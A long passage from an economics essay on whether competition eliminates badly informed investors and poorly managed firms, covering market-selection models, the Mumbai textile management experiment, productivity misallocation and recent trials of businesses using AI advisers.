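3. If the event happens, each pound she invested pays 0.60/0.55 and each of his pays 0.50/0.55, so her wealth rises by 20% relative to his. If it doesn't happen, her relative wealth falls by 20%.
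4. The average change in the logarithm of her relative wealth is 0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) = 0.020 per period.

His relative wealth therefore shrinks by about 2% in a typical period, and by half in about 34 periods. But luck can outweigh this for a long time, and after 34 periods he is ahead of her in about a quarter of cases.

The figure of 0.020 is the *relative entropy* of the truth with respect to his beliefs. If outcome *s* has a true probability *ρ*(*s*) and investor *i* believes it to be *ρᵢ*(*s*), then

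*I*(*ρᵢ*) = sum over all outcomes of *ρ*(*s*) × ln[*ρ*(*s*)/*ρᵢ*(*s*)].

Relative entropy is zero for correct beliefs and positive for all others, and it grows disproportionately with the size of the error. An investor who put the chance at 30% would be three times as far from the truth as one who said 50%, but would lose relative wealth more than nine times as fast.

Blume and Easley point out that wealth moves between these investors according to Bayes' rule, which statisticians use to revise probabilities. If a statistician began by trusting each investor's belief in proportion to that investor's wealth, and then updated by the same rule, her trust in each would always match their share of wealth. So prices can't become more accurate than the best-informed investor's beliefs. If nobody knows the true probability, prices settle at the belief closest to it.

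The price may never settle if several investors' beliefs are equally inaccurate. Someone who believed 69.5% would lose relative wealth at almost exactly the same rate as someone who believed 50%, so neither would eliminate the other and the price would swing between their beliefs indefinitely. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that with four or more possible outcomes, an investor with correct beliefs but slightly less patience can be exactly as fit as her rivals and still be eliminated, because some rival with more extreme beliefs is always having a lucky run.

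### Patience and accuracy

The investors above all save the same fraction of their wealth by assumption. In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) let investors choose how much to save and proved that, among equally patient investors, the share of wealth held by those who predict inaccurately shrinks toward zero. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) extended the result to every economy in which nobody could gain without someone else losing, as is true of competitive complete markets. In these economies, survival depends only on beliefs and patience.

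They combine the two in a *survival index*,

*sᵢ* = ln *βᵢ* − *I*(*ρᵢ*),

where *βᵢ* is the investor's discount factor, as in their model of firms. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that his consumption tends to zero.

The proof compares how much investor *i* and investor 1 value a little more consumption. When both trade as they wish at the same prices, the ratio of these marginal utilities after *t* periods is

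*u*′*ᵢ*/*u*′₁ = constant × (*β*₁/*βᵢ*)*ᵗ* × *p*₁/*pᵢ*,

where *p*₁ and *pᵢ* are the probabilities that the two investors had assigned to everything that has happened so far. By the law of large numbers, the logarithm of the ratio divided by *t* approaches *s*₁ − *sᵢ*. If investor 1 has the higher index, the ratio grows without limit. As in the proof about firms, the economy's limited output keeps her marginal utility from falling to zero, so his must become infinite, which happens only as his consumption disappears.

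Attitudes to risk don't appear in the index, but patience can easily outweigh accuracy, just as it could outweigh good advice among firms. Suppose that the mistaken investor in the example has a discount factor of 0.97 and the accurate one 0.94:

| Investor | ln *β* | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 50%, discount factor 0.97 | −0.030 | 0.020 | −0.051 |
| Believes 60%, discount factor 0.94 | −0.062 | 0 | −0.062 |

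The mistaken investor still loses his bets on average, but he now saves so much more than his rival that he outlasts him. The rival's relative wealth halves about every 61 periods, and the price settles at the wrong figure of 50%. A discount factor of 0.96 would have been enough for the mistaken investor to outlast his rival.

Selection also does much less harm to people who learn. Blume and Easley (2008) compare investors who update correctly but have different numbers of unknown quantities to estimate. Those with more to estimate learn more slowly and eventually vanish, but by the approximation in Blume and Easley's survey, each extra unknown reduces relative wealth only in inverse proportion to the square root of time. Between period 100 and period 10,000, one extra unknown would cost an investor about nine-tenths of his relative wealth, while the investor who stubbornly believed 50% would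 lose practically all of his. So in these markets, someone who ignores an adviser but keeps learning from results is in much less danger than someone who ignores both.

### When nobody can bet against a mistake

*Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) lists three situations in which the hypothesis can fail: markets are incomplete, consumption grows too quickly, or patience and beliefs are correlated. The patient but mistaken investor above is an example of the last. Growth matters because the proof relied on a limit to consumption. If the economy grows at a steady rate *g* and investors' marginal utility falls as a constant power of consumption, the survival index gains an extra term, *δᵢg*, where *δᵢ* is lower for investors whose marginal utility falls faster. These investors save less for the future because they expect to be rich then anyway. With growth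 of 3% a period, a mistaken investor with *δ* = 0 would outlast an equally patient, accurate one with *δ* = −1, because his mistake lowers his index by 0.020, while her lower saving reduces hers by 0.030.

Incomplete markets are probably the most important exception in practice. In an example from the 2008 survey, two equally patient investors can buy only one asset. One knows that each pound invested will return two pounds, while the other always expects three. Both save more when they expect higher returns, so the optimist saves more every period. He never learns from his disappointing returns, yet his share of their combined wealth keeps growing. The accurate investor's share in period *t* is 1/(1 + 1.5*ᵗ*⁻¹), which falls from half in period 1 to about 16% in period 5 and 2.5% in period 10.

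Blume and Easley concede that they contrived the example. In it, the accurate investor knows that her rival is wrong but has no way to bet on it. If she could buy a claim that paid only when his forecast failed, the market would eliminate him instead of her.

In *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, Coury and Sciubba (2009) show that the problem is general. When there are fewer assets than possible outcomes, many beliefs lead an investor to make the same trades, and some of those beliefs are wrong. Suppose someone misjudges the relative chances of a flood and a drought, but every available asset pays the same in both cases. His mistake never affects what he buys, so competition can't eliminate him for it. Coury and Sciubba also construct economies in which an investor who is impatient and has inaccurate beliefs survives and influences prices.

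Most business decisions resemble the case of incomplete markets. Nobody sells a claim that pays only if a rival has built its factory in the wrong town. An investor can bet against the rival's shares, but their price also depends on everything else the firm does. So although the selection hypothesis looks most convincing in financial markets, its strongest proofs don't apply directly to firms that ignore advice.

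### Do reckless traders win as a group?

Another challenge comes from two papers by De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann on *noise traders*, people who trade on worthless information. The 1990 paper showed that noise traders can earn higher average returns than well-informed traders, because they take more risk without realising it. But it fixed the number of noise traders in advance, so it couldn't establish whether they would survive. The 1991 paper argued that noise traders could survive as a group, since most fail but a few do so well that the group's share of wealth rises.

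Blume and Easley examine this argument with a simpler model, in which each trader bets on tosses of his own coin and a correct bet pays double. Suppose that the coins land heads 60% of the time. Informed traders bet 60% of their money on heads, while noise traders, who believe that heads comes up 90% of the time, bet 90%. Before any spending, their wealth changes as follows:

| Traders | Average change per toss | Typical change per toss |
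|---|---|---|
| Informed | +4% | +2% |
| Noise | +16% | −25% |

The noise traders' lead in average wealth keeps growing only while some of them stay lucky. After ten tosses, a large group of noise traders would have about three times as much money as an equally large group of informed traders. After 100 tosses, the noise traders' average would depend mostly on people whose coins had landed heads about 93 times, and fewer than one trader in ten trillion would be that lucky. In any real population, the noise traders would be almost penniless by then. Blume and Easley object that De Long and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by making the number of traders infinite before letting time run on.

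This objection seems right for the very long run but less decisive over the periods that matter to most people. With ten tosses and a million traders, the group that misjudges the odds comes out ahead. De Long and colleagues also took prices as given, so their traders weren't winning money from one another. If noise traders had held most of the wealth, prices would have reflected their mistakes, giving informed traders better bets.

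### Fifty years or five hundred

The proofs show what happens eventually, but not how long it takes. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied investors who are wrong about how fast the economy will grow on average. If everyone has the same preferences, these investors eventually vanish, but in his calibrations the process is "excessively slow". He also found that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with persistent and substantial errors dominate the market.

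Easley and Yang's *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices* reaches similar conclusions about investors who have correct beliefs but mind losses more than they enjoy gains. They invest too cautiously, and their share of wealth eventually shrinks toward zero, but in calibrated economies they still have, on average, more than half of their initial share after 100 years. The outcome can reverse if they are 2% more patient than other investors.

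Selection is much faster when investors have many separate chances to be wrong. *High-Speed Natural Selection in Financial Markets with Large State Spaces* (Fedyk and Walden, 2007) found that the time needed to eliminate irrational investors is often inversely proportional to the number of stocks. If it took 500 years with one stock, it would take about one year with 500. The coin-like example above behaves the same way, because relative entropy adds up across independent events. An investor who misjudged 34 such events a year, and bet on all of them, would lose half of his relative wealth in one year rather than in 34 years.

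Real stocks are not independent, since a recession hurts most of them at once. This may be why Fedyk and Walden's calibration to US data gives about fifty years rather than one. A later calibration in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013) estimates that an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of his wealth in about 25 years, or roughly 11% a year.

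Even 25 years is a large part of an investing career, and many people would retire, die or change their methods before selection eliminated them. Blume and Easley justify leaving imitation out of their models by arguing that people in financial markets learn from one another much more slowly than they trade. But frequent trading doesn't by itself make selection fast. A hundred trades based on the same mistaken view of the economy are closer to one bet than to a hundred separate bets.

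### Who has the money and who sets the price

Selection could affect the rest of the economy mainly through prices, because prices determine which companies can raise money cheaply. Economists once assumed that prices would be accurate if and only if investors with accurate beliefs held most of the wealth, but three results show that one condition can hold without the other.

An investor can survive in a market while having little influence on prices. Easley and Yang's loss-averse investors keep much of their wealth for a century, but they soon have little effect on the price of risk, which is the extra return shares must offer, because they choose not to buy shares and so leave the other investors to determine it.

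Leonid Kogan, Stephen Ross and colleagues found the reverse, that investors can influence prices without surviving. In their model, people care only about their wealth at a final date. In *Market selection in large economies*, Massari (2019) explains that mispricing can persist in this model if the investors who don't survive are overconfident about assets that pay off only in extremely unlikely events. An investor with little wealth can still move the price of a claim on a rare disaster if he is willing to pay far more for it than anyone else, so in such cases the wealth of mistaken investors is a poor measure of the damage they do.

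Massari adds a case in which the accurate investors vanish and prices become accurate anyway. His example uses an urn that starts with one red and one white ball. In each period someone draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Early draws therefore have a lasting effect, and the share of red balls settles at a level nobody could have predicted.

Skilled investors in this economy see the contents of the urn before every draw, so they know the true odds. Each unskilled investor holds a fixed opinion about the chance of red and never revises it. There is a continuum of unskilled investors, whose opinions cover every value between 0 and 1. Whatever proportion of red the urn settles on, some of their opinions will match it by luck.

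As lucky unskilled investors gain wealth and the others lose it, the unskilled group collectively bets as if it knew the true odds. Neither group is then more accurate, so the outcome depends on which group saves more. If investors respond strongly enough to high expected returns, the unskilled save more, because each expects to do very well from their own theory. The skilled group then slowly vanishes. For one choice of preferences, its relative consumption falls with the square root of time.

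The example needs an extremely wide range of opinions, and no real market has infinitely many investors. But the rich investors in Massari's economy, like Borel's successful coin-tossers, are the people whose guesses happened to be right. This is a reason not to infer skill from survival, even where prices are accurate.

### Losing traders and their replacements

None of these models includes new investors who arrive every year with new savings and make new mistakes. Taiwan's stock market shows how much this matters. Day traders, who buy and sell the same shares within a day, face about as much competition as anyone can. They learn their results within hours, and little stops them from quitting or others from starting. Taiwan's day traders as a group lost money after fees in each of the fifteen years for which researchers had complete data.

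Poor results made traders more likely to quit, so selection was occurring. But many kept trading after long periods of losses, and newcomers sustained the group, as in the earlier calculation of entry and exit.

If traders as a group lose money year after year, newcomers with no special reason to believe in their own ability would do better not to start, even if their aim is to find out whether they have talent. Someone might reasonably accept a year of small losses for a chance of discovering a lucrative skill, but in such a group each year's recruits lose money on average over their whole careers, even counting the few who turn out to be talented. This is because, when entry and exit are stable, a single year contains beginners, survivors and people about to give up in the same proportions as the careers of one year's recruits.

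Fees account for part of these losses, so not all of them reflect inaccurate beliefs. The survival models leave out fees. With fees included, a frequent trader would lose money faster than relative entropy alone implies. Even so, the behaviour persisted after individual traders left.

### Ignoring a machine's forecast

The same models give some idea of what would happen to investors who ignore an AI system's forecasts. Suppose the accurate investor in the first example got her figure of 60% from such a system, while her rival could also use it but trusted his own estimate of 50%. If the two were equally patient, his wealth relative to hers would halve in about 34 periods.

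A third investor might also ignore the system but spread her money across all claims in proportion to their prices, roughly as an index fund does. In the logarithmic example, an investor's share of wealth is multiplied each period by the ratio of her belief to the price. This investor in effect adopts the price as her belief, so the ratio is always one and her share stays the same. As the investors who follow the AI system get richer, the price also moves towards the system's forecast, and she benefits from the forecast without consulting the system. Selection threatens investors who bet against a better forecast, and she avoids that threat by not betting. A manufacturer has no comparable option, because it has to choose a location for its factory.

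Following the system could also become the mistake. If the system's estimate were 55% and its followers held nearly all the wealth, the price would also be about 55%. An investor who rejected its advice and correctly believed the probability was 60% would gain on the followers by exploiting the error in the price, though her wealth relative to theirs would double only about every 136 periods.

Fund managers mostly invest other people's money, so the amount they manage can shrink because their investments do badly or because their clients leave. Client departures could in principle have a much faster effect than compounding, but clients, like the owner of a football club, have trouble telling good decisions from luck. Suppose that following machine forecasts adds 2 points a year to a manager's returns, and that luck makes each manager's results vary independently by 5 points a year. By the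 earlier rule, a client would need about 50 years to tell a manager who follows the forecasts from one who doesn't.

A convincing test would have to measure these two movements of money separately and record how managers used the forecasts, since a firm that buys an AI system may still overrule it. The test would also have to account for marketing, because clients who are attracted to AI might move their money to funds that advertise it before those funds have earned any extra return. Managers would then have a reason to defer visibly to the AI even if its advice were no better than their own judgment.

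## Indian textile factories without standard management practices

Professional Go players and football coaches could look up the advice they followed or ignored, but many factory owners have never been told what they are doing wrong. In 2008, large weaving firms near Mumbai often had no system for storing yarn and kept no useful record of what caused the flaws in their cloth, although factories in Europe, Japan and the US had long done both. These firms stayed in business despite having plenty of local rivals.

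For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues sent consultants into some of the plants and compared the results with those of other plants to find out how much the plants lost by not using these practices.

### The experiment

The 17 firms in the study ran 28 plants. The average firm had about 270 employees and sales of $7.5 million a year, according to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. These firms were among the largest 1% of Indian manufacturers. Their looms ran day and night, every day of the year. Oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours were so common that checking and mending cloth took up 19% of the factory workforce.

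The researchers assigned 11 firms at random to receive help and kept the other 6 as controls. In the first month, consultants from an international firm spent about 15 days at each plant in both groups. They set up measurements of output, quality, inventory and energy use, then gave each plant an analysis of its weaknesses with recommendations. For the next four months they worked only with the treatment plants, spending about 15 days a month at each to help managers introduce 38 practices. After that they visited the plants in both groups for a day or two a month, in return for data.

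The practices were simple. Staff cleared the factory floor so that people and materials could move safely. They recorded each defect by type and reviewed the records daily to address the causes. The factories also serviced machines routinely instead of waiting for breakdowns, tracked their yarn stocks, and offered workers and managers bonuses for good performance.

Quality defects fell by 43% and the stock of yarn by about 22%. Output rose by 9.4% and productivity (output relative to the labour, capital and materials used) by 16.6% within a year. From these changes, Bloom and colleagues estimated that annual profits rose by about $325,000 per treated plant. The consulting would have cost about $250,000 per plant at market rates, so an owner who paid for it would have recovered the money in the first year. Average sales were about $4.6 million per plant, so a plant that gained $325,000 could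 have cut its prices by about 7% and earned as much as before on the same amount of cloth.

These estimates come from only 17 firms, all of them volunteers. Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fair, but owners who agreed to take part may have been unusually open to changing how they worked. Still, the results count against the view, held by some economists, that no management style is better than another on average and that each firm tends to have the style that suits it. If that were true of these firms, introducing the same 38 practices everywhere should have done about as much harm as good.

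### Unaware, unconvinced or unwilling

Bloom and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of information. Owners had generally heard of the most common practices, such as recording defects and machine downtime, but didn't believe they would be profitable. Many thought their quality was good enough because it was no worse than that of other local mills. They were often unaware of less common practices, such as daily factory meetings and written operating procedures. J-PAL calls this evidence speculative. It comes largely from the consultants' record of why each plant hadn't adopted each practice, and consultants might be inclined to blame ignorance. As the project went on, the consultants increasingly recorded other reasons, including the owner's lack of time.

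Bloom and colleagues suggest that consulting firms were unable to sell their advice, despite its apparent value, because owners couldn't tell a good offer from a bad one. Salespeople constantly approached them with promises to cut the cost of everything from telephone calls to raw materials. Consultants could in principle have worked for a share of the extra profit, but owners who hid profits from the tax authorities were unlikely to reveal them to a consultant.

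An owner who has never heard of daily meetings hasn't ignored advice about them, so he isn't a non-deferring actor. An owner who knows about defect records and thinks them a waste of time is closer to being one, although nobody has examined his factory and told him to keep them. The control firms are closer still, because they received recommendations. The Innovation Growth Lab puts the consultants' time at an average of 273 hours in control plants and 781 in treatment plants. Treatment plants raised the share of the 38 practices they used by about 38 percentage points, while control plants raised theirs by about 12. Much of what the experiment measured was therefore the value that help in carrying out advice adds to the advice itself. Because the control plants also received advice, the estimates probably understate the treatment plants' advantage over mills that no consultant had visited.

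The clearest refusals came before the experiment began, when the researchers offered 66 firms free consulting and 49 either weren't interested or wouldn't commit the time. Some of those owners may have doubted that it was really free. They are the closest this case has to competitors who turned down better advice, but the experiment couldn't measure what they lost by refusing. The researchers randomly assigned intensive help among the willing firms, which makes the estimate of the practices' value credible. For the same reason, the experiment can't show what sort of owners refuse advice or whether refusing puts them out of business.

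### No sons, no brothers

In a policy brief on the experiment, Bloom (2011) explains why a 7% cost advantage didn't threaten the mills that lacked it. In every firm in the sample, members of the owning family held all the senior management posts, so a firm could add plants only if it had adult male relatives to run them. The owner of one of the best-managed firms said he couldn't expand because he had "no sons, no brothers". New competitors had trouble raising money, and heavy tariffs kept out foreign cloth.

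Owners kept management in the family because they feared that outsiders would steal from them and that the courts would do little about it. Bloom and colleagues found that a firm's employment had a correlation of about 0.7 with the number of brothers and sons its leading director had, and only about 0.2 with the quality of its management. With so few firms neither figure is precise, but the difference suggests that a firm's size depended much more on the owner's family than on how well he ran his factories.

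This goes further than Winter's point that weak competition leaves badly run firms with slack. Even fierce competition for customers would have shifted little business between firms while the best ones could not grow.

The new practices may have eased this limit. Once owners had daily figures on output and defects, they could monitor a plant from a distance, and they let plant managers make more decisions. Within three years the treatment firms had also opened more plants than the control firms. The Inter-American Development Bank's catalogue of the experiment's results lists the effect as 0.22 extra plants per firm, with a standard error of 0.12. The effect is just under two standard errors, so the evidence that better-managed firms grew faster is much weaker than the evidence that they produced cloth more efficiently.

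### What was left after nine years

In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) returned to the firms nine years after the experiment. The treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used many more than the control plants did. The reasons firms gave most often included managers leaving and directors being short of time. Practices seem to have lasted only while someone in the plant insisted on them. The gap between two firms can therefore close because the better-managed firm drops practices, as well as because the other firm copies them.

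Many of the practices had spread from the treatment plants to other plants owned by the same firm, but few had spread to other firms in the study. Go professionals copied one another within months, but anyone can replay their public games. A mill owner doesn't see his rival's defect log. At most, he sees that the rival's cloth has fewer stains, which could have many causes.

Even a complete list of the firms that had closed by then would provide little evidence on whether the treatment affected survival. If control firms closed at 10% a year and treatment firms at 8%, the rates in the earlier calculation of entry and exit, about 61% of control firms and 53% of treatment firms would have closed after nine years. That difference is smaller than the 17 points by which a single closure changes the rate in the control group, which has only six firms.

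### Efficient factories and profitable ones

Wide differences in productivity between neighbouring factories are normal. In his research survey *What Determines Productivity?*, Syverson (2010) reports that within a narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th. For China and India, he cites ratios of more than five to one. The differences also tend to last from year to year, so they aren't just luck.

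The figures for China and India come from the work of Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, who asked how much each country loses because labour and capital are in the wrong plants. They looked at *revenue productivity*, which is the price of a plant's product multiplied by the quantity it makes from each unit of input:

revenue productivity = price × physical productivity.

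Suppose another $1,000 of labour and capital would bring in $3,000 at one mill and $1,000 at another. Moving $1,000 of inputs from the second mill to the first would then add $2,000 to the value of output. As the first mill grows, it has to lower its price to sell more, so the gain from each further move shrinks, reaching zero when the two mills' revenue productivity is equal. The ideal is therefore to leave some inputs with less efficient mills because, as NBER's *Productivity and Misallocation* points out, customers value having different products to choose from.

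A well-run mill whose owner has no brothers would show up in such data as a plant with high revenue productivity that fails to grow. Hsieh and Klenow calculated that if gaps in revenue productivity between plants shrank to US levels, manufacturing productivity would rise by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India, without any plant improving its methods. These figures may be too high. Rotemberg and White (2017) stress that errors in the data can look like misallocation, a problem Hsieh and Klenow had acknowledged. If a clerk leaves a zero off a plant's wage bill, the plant appears ten times as productive per rupee of wages. To the extent that Indian and Chinese records contain more such errors than American ones, part of the estimated gain comes from bad data rather than real misallocation.

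High revenue productivity can also reflect a high price. One bakery might make 120 loaves from £100 of inputs and sell them at 90p each, for £108. Another might make only 100 loaves from the same inputs but, as the only bakery in its town, charge £1.15 each, for £115. The second bakery is less efficient but more profitable, so if hard times close one of them, it will probably be the first.

*Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) separated the effect of a plant's efficiency on its survival from the effect of demand for its products. It studied US industries, such as bread, sugar and ready-mixed concrete, where the census recorded physical quantities as well as revenue. More efficient plants tended to charge lower prices, so researchers who measured only revenue had understated those plants' efficiency. They had also mixed up the effect of being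 efficient with the effect of having customers who would pay more. Efficiency and strong demand both helped a plant to survive, but differences in demand mattered more.

Competition in these industries therefore selected for profit, and technical efficiency mattered only as far as it added to profit. The consultants in Mumbai mostly advised on efficiency. A mill that halved its defects could still lose to a wasteful one that had loyal buyers or no competitor nearby.

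### Replacement and improvement

An industry can become more productive even if no plant in it improves. Take two plants of equal size with productivity of 100 and 80, for an average of 90. If the second closes and a new plant with productivity of 110 takes over its share of the market, the average rises to 105. The average would also have risen to 105 if both original plants had improved by 15 points. Economists follow individual plants through the census to split productivity growth into three parts: improvement within plants that stay open, shifts of business between those plants, and the replacement of closing plants by new ones.

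Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan estimated that replacement accounted for about a quarter of productivity growth in US manufacturing between 1977 and 1987, and improvement within plants for about half. Most of the rest came from plants that grew and improved at the same time. In retailing, by contrast, Syverson reports that the same three economists found that almost all productivity growth in the 1990s came from efficient branches of national chains replacing less efficient single-store firms. A chain can open another shop with the same systems and a hired manager, which the Mumbai mill owners felt unable to do.

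Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson add a reason to think the contribution of new plants is larger than it looks. New plants charge less than established ones, so revenue-based measures understate their efficiency.

Competition also seems to improve management, which it could do by closing bad firms or by making their managers try harder. Ready-mixed concrete is a useful industry for distinguishing the two, because it hardens on the way to the customer, so each town is roughly its own market. Syverson had found that concrete plants in dense markets, where builders can easily switch supplier, were more productive on average and differed less in productivity, as they would if competition had removed the worst. But Matthew Backus (2020) tested this explanation on the same industry in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* and found no sign that unproductive plants were more likely to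 close in more competitive markets, or that more business moved to the productive ones. The plants that faced more competition were just more productive, perhaps because they specialised or their managers worked harder.

Two other cases are consistent with Backus's finding. When Brazilian iron ore began to threaten US producers around the Great Lakes in the early 1980s, their output per worker roughly doubled within a few years. Syverson attributes this mainly to mines relaxing work rules that had kept them overstaffed. The government controls closures of English public hospitals, so competition can't easily remove a badly run one. Even so, Nicholas Bloom, Carol Propper and colleagues (2015) found that having an extra rival nearby raised a hospital's management quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They could be fairly confident that competition was the cause, because governments avoid closing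 hospitals in constituencies they fear losing at the next election, which leaves some areas with more hospitals for reasons unrelated to management.

If this pattern is general, intense competition would make firms follow good advice mostly by frightening their existing managers. This works only if those managers know what to change. Managers at the Great Lakes mines knew which work rules were wasteful, but an owner in Mumbai who had never heard of a daily defect meeting couldn't have introduced one, however worried he was.

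### Whether selection has weakened

Decker and colleagues found that employment at US businesses had become less responsive to productivity, even though the productivity changes that hit individual businesses had become more unequal, which gave them more to respond to. They also found signs that the weaker response had held back productivity in the economy as a whole. Recessions may also have become less effective at moving jobs from less productive to more productive plants. Earlier recessions had sped up this movement, but Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger found that the effect was weaker in the recession of 2007–2009.

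This evidence doesn't show that bad management has become safe. A productive firm that can expand by buying software or hiring abroad may add few workers at home, so employment figures would barely reflect its success. Unproductive plants were also still more likely to close than productive ones.

India may have moved in the other direction. In *Contract Labor and Establishment Growth in India*, Bertrand, Hsieh and Tsivanidis (2025) studied a labour law that makes it costly for factories with more than 100 workers to dismiss staff. A firm that can't easily shrink has reason to be careful about growing, and they suggest this may be one reason Indian factories expand so little as they age. The law doesn't protect workers hired through contractors, and large factories came to rely on them much more heavily between 2000 and 2015. Over that period, large factories became more willing to take on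 workers, and the number of very large factories rose. Contract labour makes it easier for a well-run mill to staff another shed of looms, but the owner still has to find a manager he trusts to run it.

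## Firms that use or refuse AI advice

The consultants who helped the Mumbai mills would normally have charged far more than most businesses could pay. A chatbot's advice costs almost nothing, so the owner of a market stall can now ask one how to price her stock. Recent experiments provide some evidence on whether such advice makes businesses more profitable, but much less on whether businesses that ignore it close.

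Using AI is also different from deferring to it. A bakery owner who has a chatbot write her adverts is using AI, but she defers to it only if she regularly lets it decide things like what to bake or whether to open a second shop.

### An adviser on WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI adviser on 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, whose businesses included poultry farms, fast-food stalls and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a degree and had been in business for a year. Most made between $15 and $340 a month.

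About half of the owners, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant unlimited questions on WhatsApp. It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The researchers had instructed it to tailor its advice to small Kenyan businesses, so an owner who needed money would hear about savings groups rather than venture capital. The other owners received ordinary business guides, which almost nobody used, and were told nothing about AI. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, four-fifths of the entrepreneurs had never used generative AI before.

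Over the next two months, access to the assistant made no detectable difference on average to an index of revenue and profit. The more favourable of two estimates was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. The version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* published in *Management Science* reports that the half of businesses with weaker results before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while the stronger half "may have benefited" by over 15%. If one business earns $200 a month and another $50, changes of that size would leave them with $230 and $45, so the first would earn about five times as much as the second instead of four.

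The evidence for the weaker businesses' loss is stronger than the evidence for the stronger businesses' gain. In the working paper, if the assistant had no effect, a loss this large would have arisen by chance less than 1% of the time, and a gain this large about 7% of the time. Both estimates rely on figures that the owners reported themselves.

The result surprised the researchers, because earlier experiments with generative AI had found clear average benefits, with the least skilled workers gaining most. In those experiments, people used AI for narrow tasks such as writing press releases or answering customers, whereas running a business also involves deciding which tasks are worth doing.

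### Choosing among two dozen suggestions

Otis and colleagues looked for an explanation in the messages between owners and the AI. The average user sent about 17 messages and got nearly 24 suggestions. Weaker and stronger owners asked about similar things and received similar advice. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict from an owner's questions whether the owner was in the weaker or stronger half. It did no better than chance, and it also failed when they used the AI's answers instead.

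Owners of weaker and stronger businesses reported making different changes. Among the weaker businesses without the assistant, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the assistant raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Discounts are risky for a shop with thin margins. If an item costs the shop 80 shillings and sells for 100, a 10% discount halves the profit on each sale, so the shop has to sell twice as many to earn the same. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their own business. One found another source of power for blackouts, another rented out gaming accessories in his internet café, and a third introduced a car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

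This explanation is plausible but not proven. The researchers devised the text analysis after seeing the main result. It shows which changes owners reported, but not how each change affected profits. Weaker businesses may also have had less money for changes more ambitious than a discount.

Every owner in the trial ignored most of the assistant's advice, because nobody could act on two dozen suggestions in two months. The trial therefore doesn't cleanly separate owners who followed advice from owners who ignored it. The stronger owners seem to have done well by ignoring the right suggestions. A weaker owner who cut his prices on the assistant's suggestion was following advice, but he would probably have earned more without the assistant. If competition then closed the least profitable businesses, weak businesses that had used the assistant would tend to close sooner than weak ones that hadn't.

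The same may not happen with today's AI systems, which are far more capable than GPT-4. A better adviser might ask about margins before recommending a discount, leaving the owner with less to filter out. But it would still have only the information owners gave it, and an owner who doesn't realise that margins matter may not mention them.

The benefit would also be hard to see from outside. In the working paper, the stronger businesses gained an estimated 0.19 standard deviations. If results were normally distributed, a randomly chosen user would do better than a randomly chosen non-user only about 55% of the time, so a lender could not tell from two shops' accounts which owner had the adviser.

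### Who fails during the costly first years

The early dip in productivity that McElheran and colleagues found at American factories matters for selection because most firms keep only a small part of their revenue as profit. Suppose a factory spends $95 on inputs for every $100 of goods it sells. If its productivity falls by 1.3%, the smaller of the two estimated losses, the same goods cost about $96.25 to make and a quarter of the profit disappears. The larger estimate, for businesses on the margin of adopting, was 44%. If that loss applied to all of the factory's inputs, the goods would cost about $170 to make. Few firms could survive that for long without rich owners or patient lenders, so either the estimate is too high for a typical adopter or the firms involved had a lot of support.

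The first firms to fail could therefore be ones that adopted AI rather than ones that refused it. Survival would depend more on reserves than on willingness to follow AI advice. A large chain can try an AI planning system in one branch and absorb the loss, while a firm with a single factory has to risk all of its output. If adopting AI helped large firms survive and made small ones more likely to fail, observers might attribute the difference to deference when it came mostly from access to money.

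Studies that follow only survivors can miss this entirely. Suppose 100 firms adopt AI, and 30 of them fail during the dip while the remaining 70 grow by 20%. Another 100 firms of the same size refuse AI and do not grow or shrink. The average surviving adopter is 20% larger than the average refuser, but the adopters as a group have shrunk by 16%.

Chatbots may not cause such a deep dip, since firms can use them without rebuilding a production line. But the weaker Kenyan businesses lost money even though the assistant was free.

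### Games that nobody designed

The Kenyan owners always made their own decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested what happens when the person is left out. They wanted to know whether people have better taste than AI, meaning a better sense of what other people will like, and whether customers prefer products that a human helped make.

The experiment set up a small market in computer games. Each producer started with a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and improved it by sending three rounds of messages to an AI coding agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Between rounds, producers could play the game and think about what to change. For the AI-only games, another Anthropic model wrote one paragraph describing a better version, and the same coding agent built it. Nobody tested or revised the result. Other participants, acting as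 customers, then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play the new game instead of the plain one. The producers earned whatever the customers were willing to pay.

Customers would pay 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for the humans'. The researchers then recruited 180 people who worked in creative jobs, including 51 from the video-game industry. Customers rated their games above the amateurs' but would still pay 0.16 standard deviations less for them than for the AI's. Customers also rated the AI's games as more creative, more fun and more polished.

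Producers did not predict this. Amateurs expected customers to pay 9 cents more for their games than for the AI's, and professionals expected 17 cents more. But two-thirds of the amateurs and some of the professionals watched the AI work, and as soon as they read its idea, they predicted on average that customers would pay more for the AI's game.

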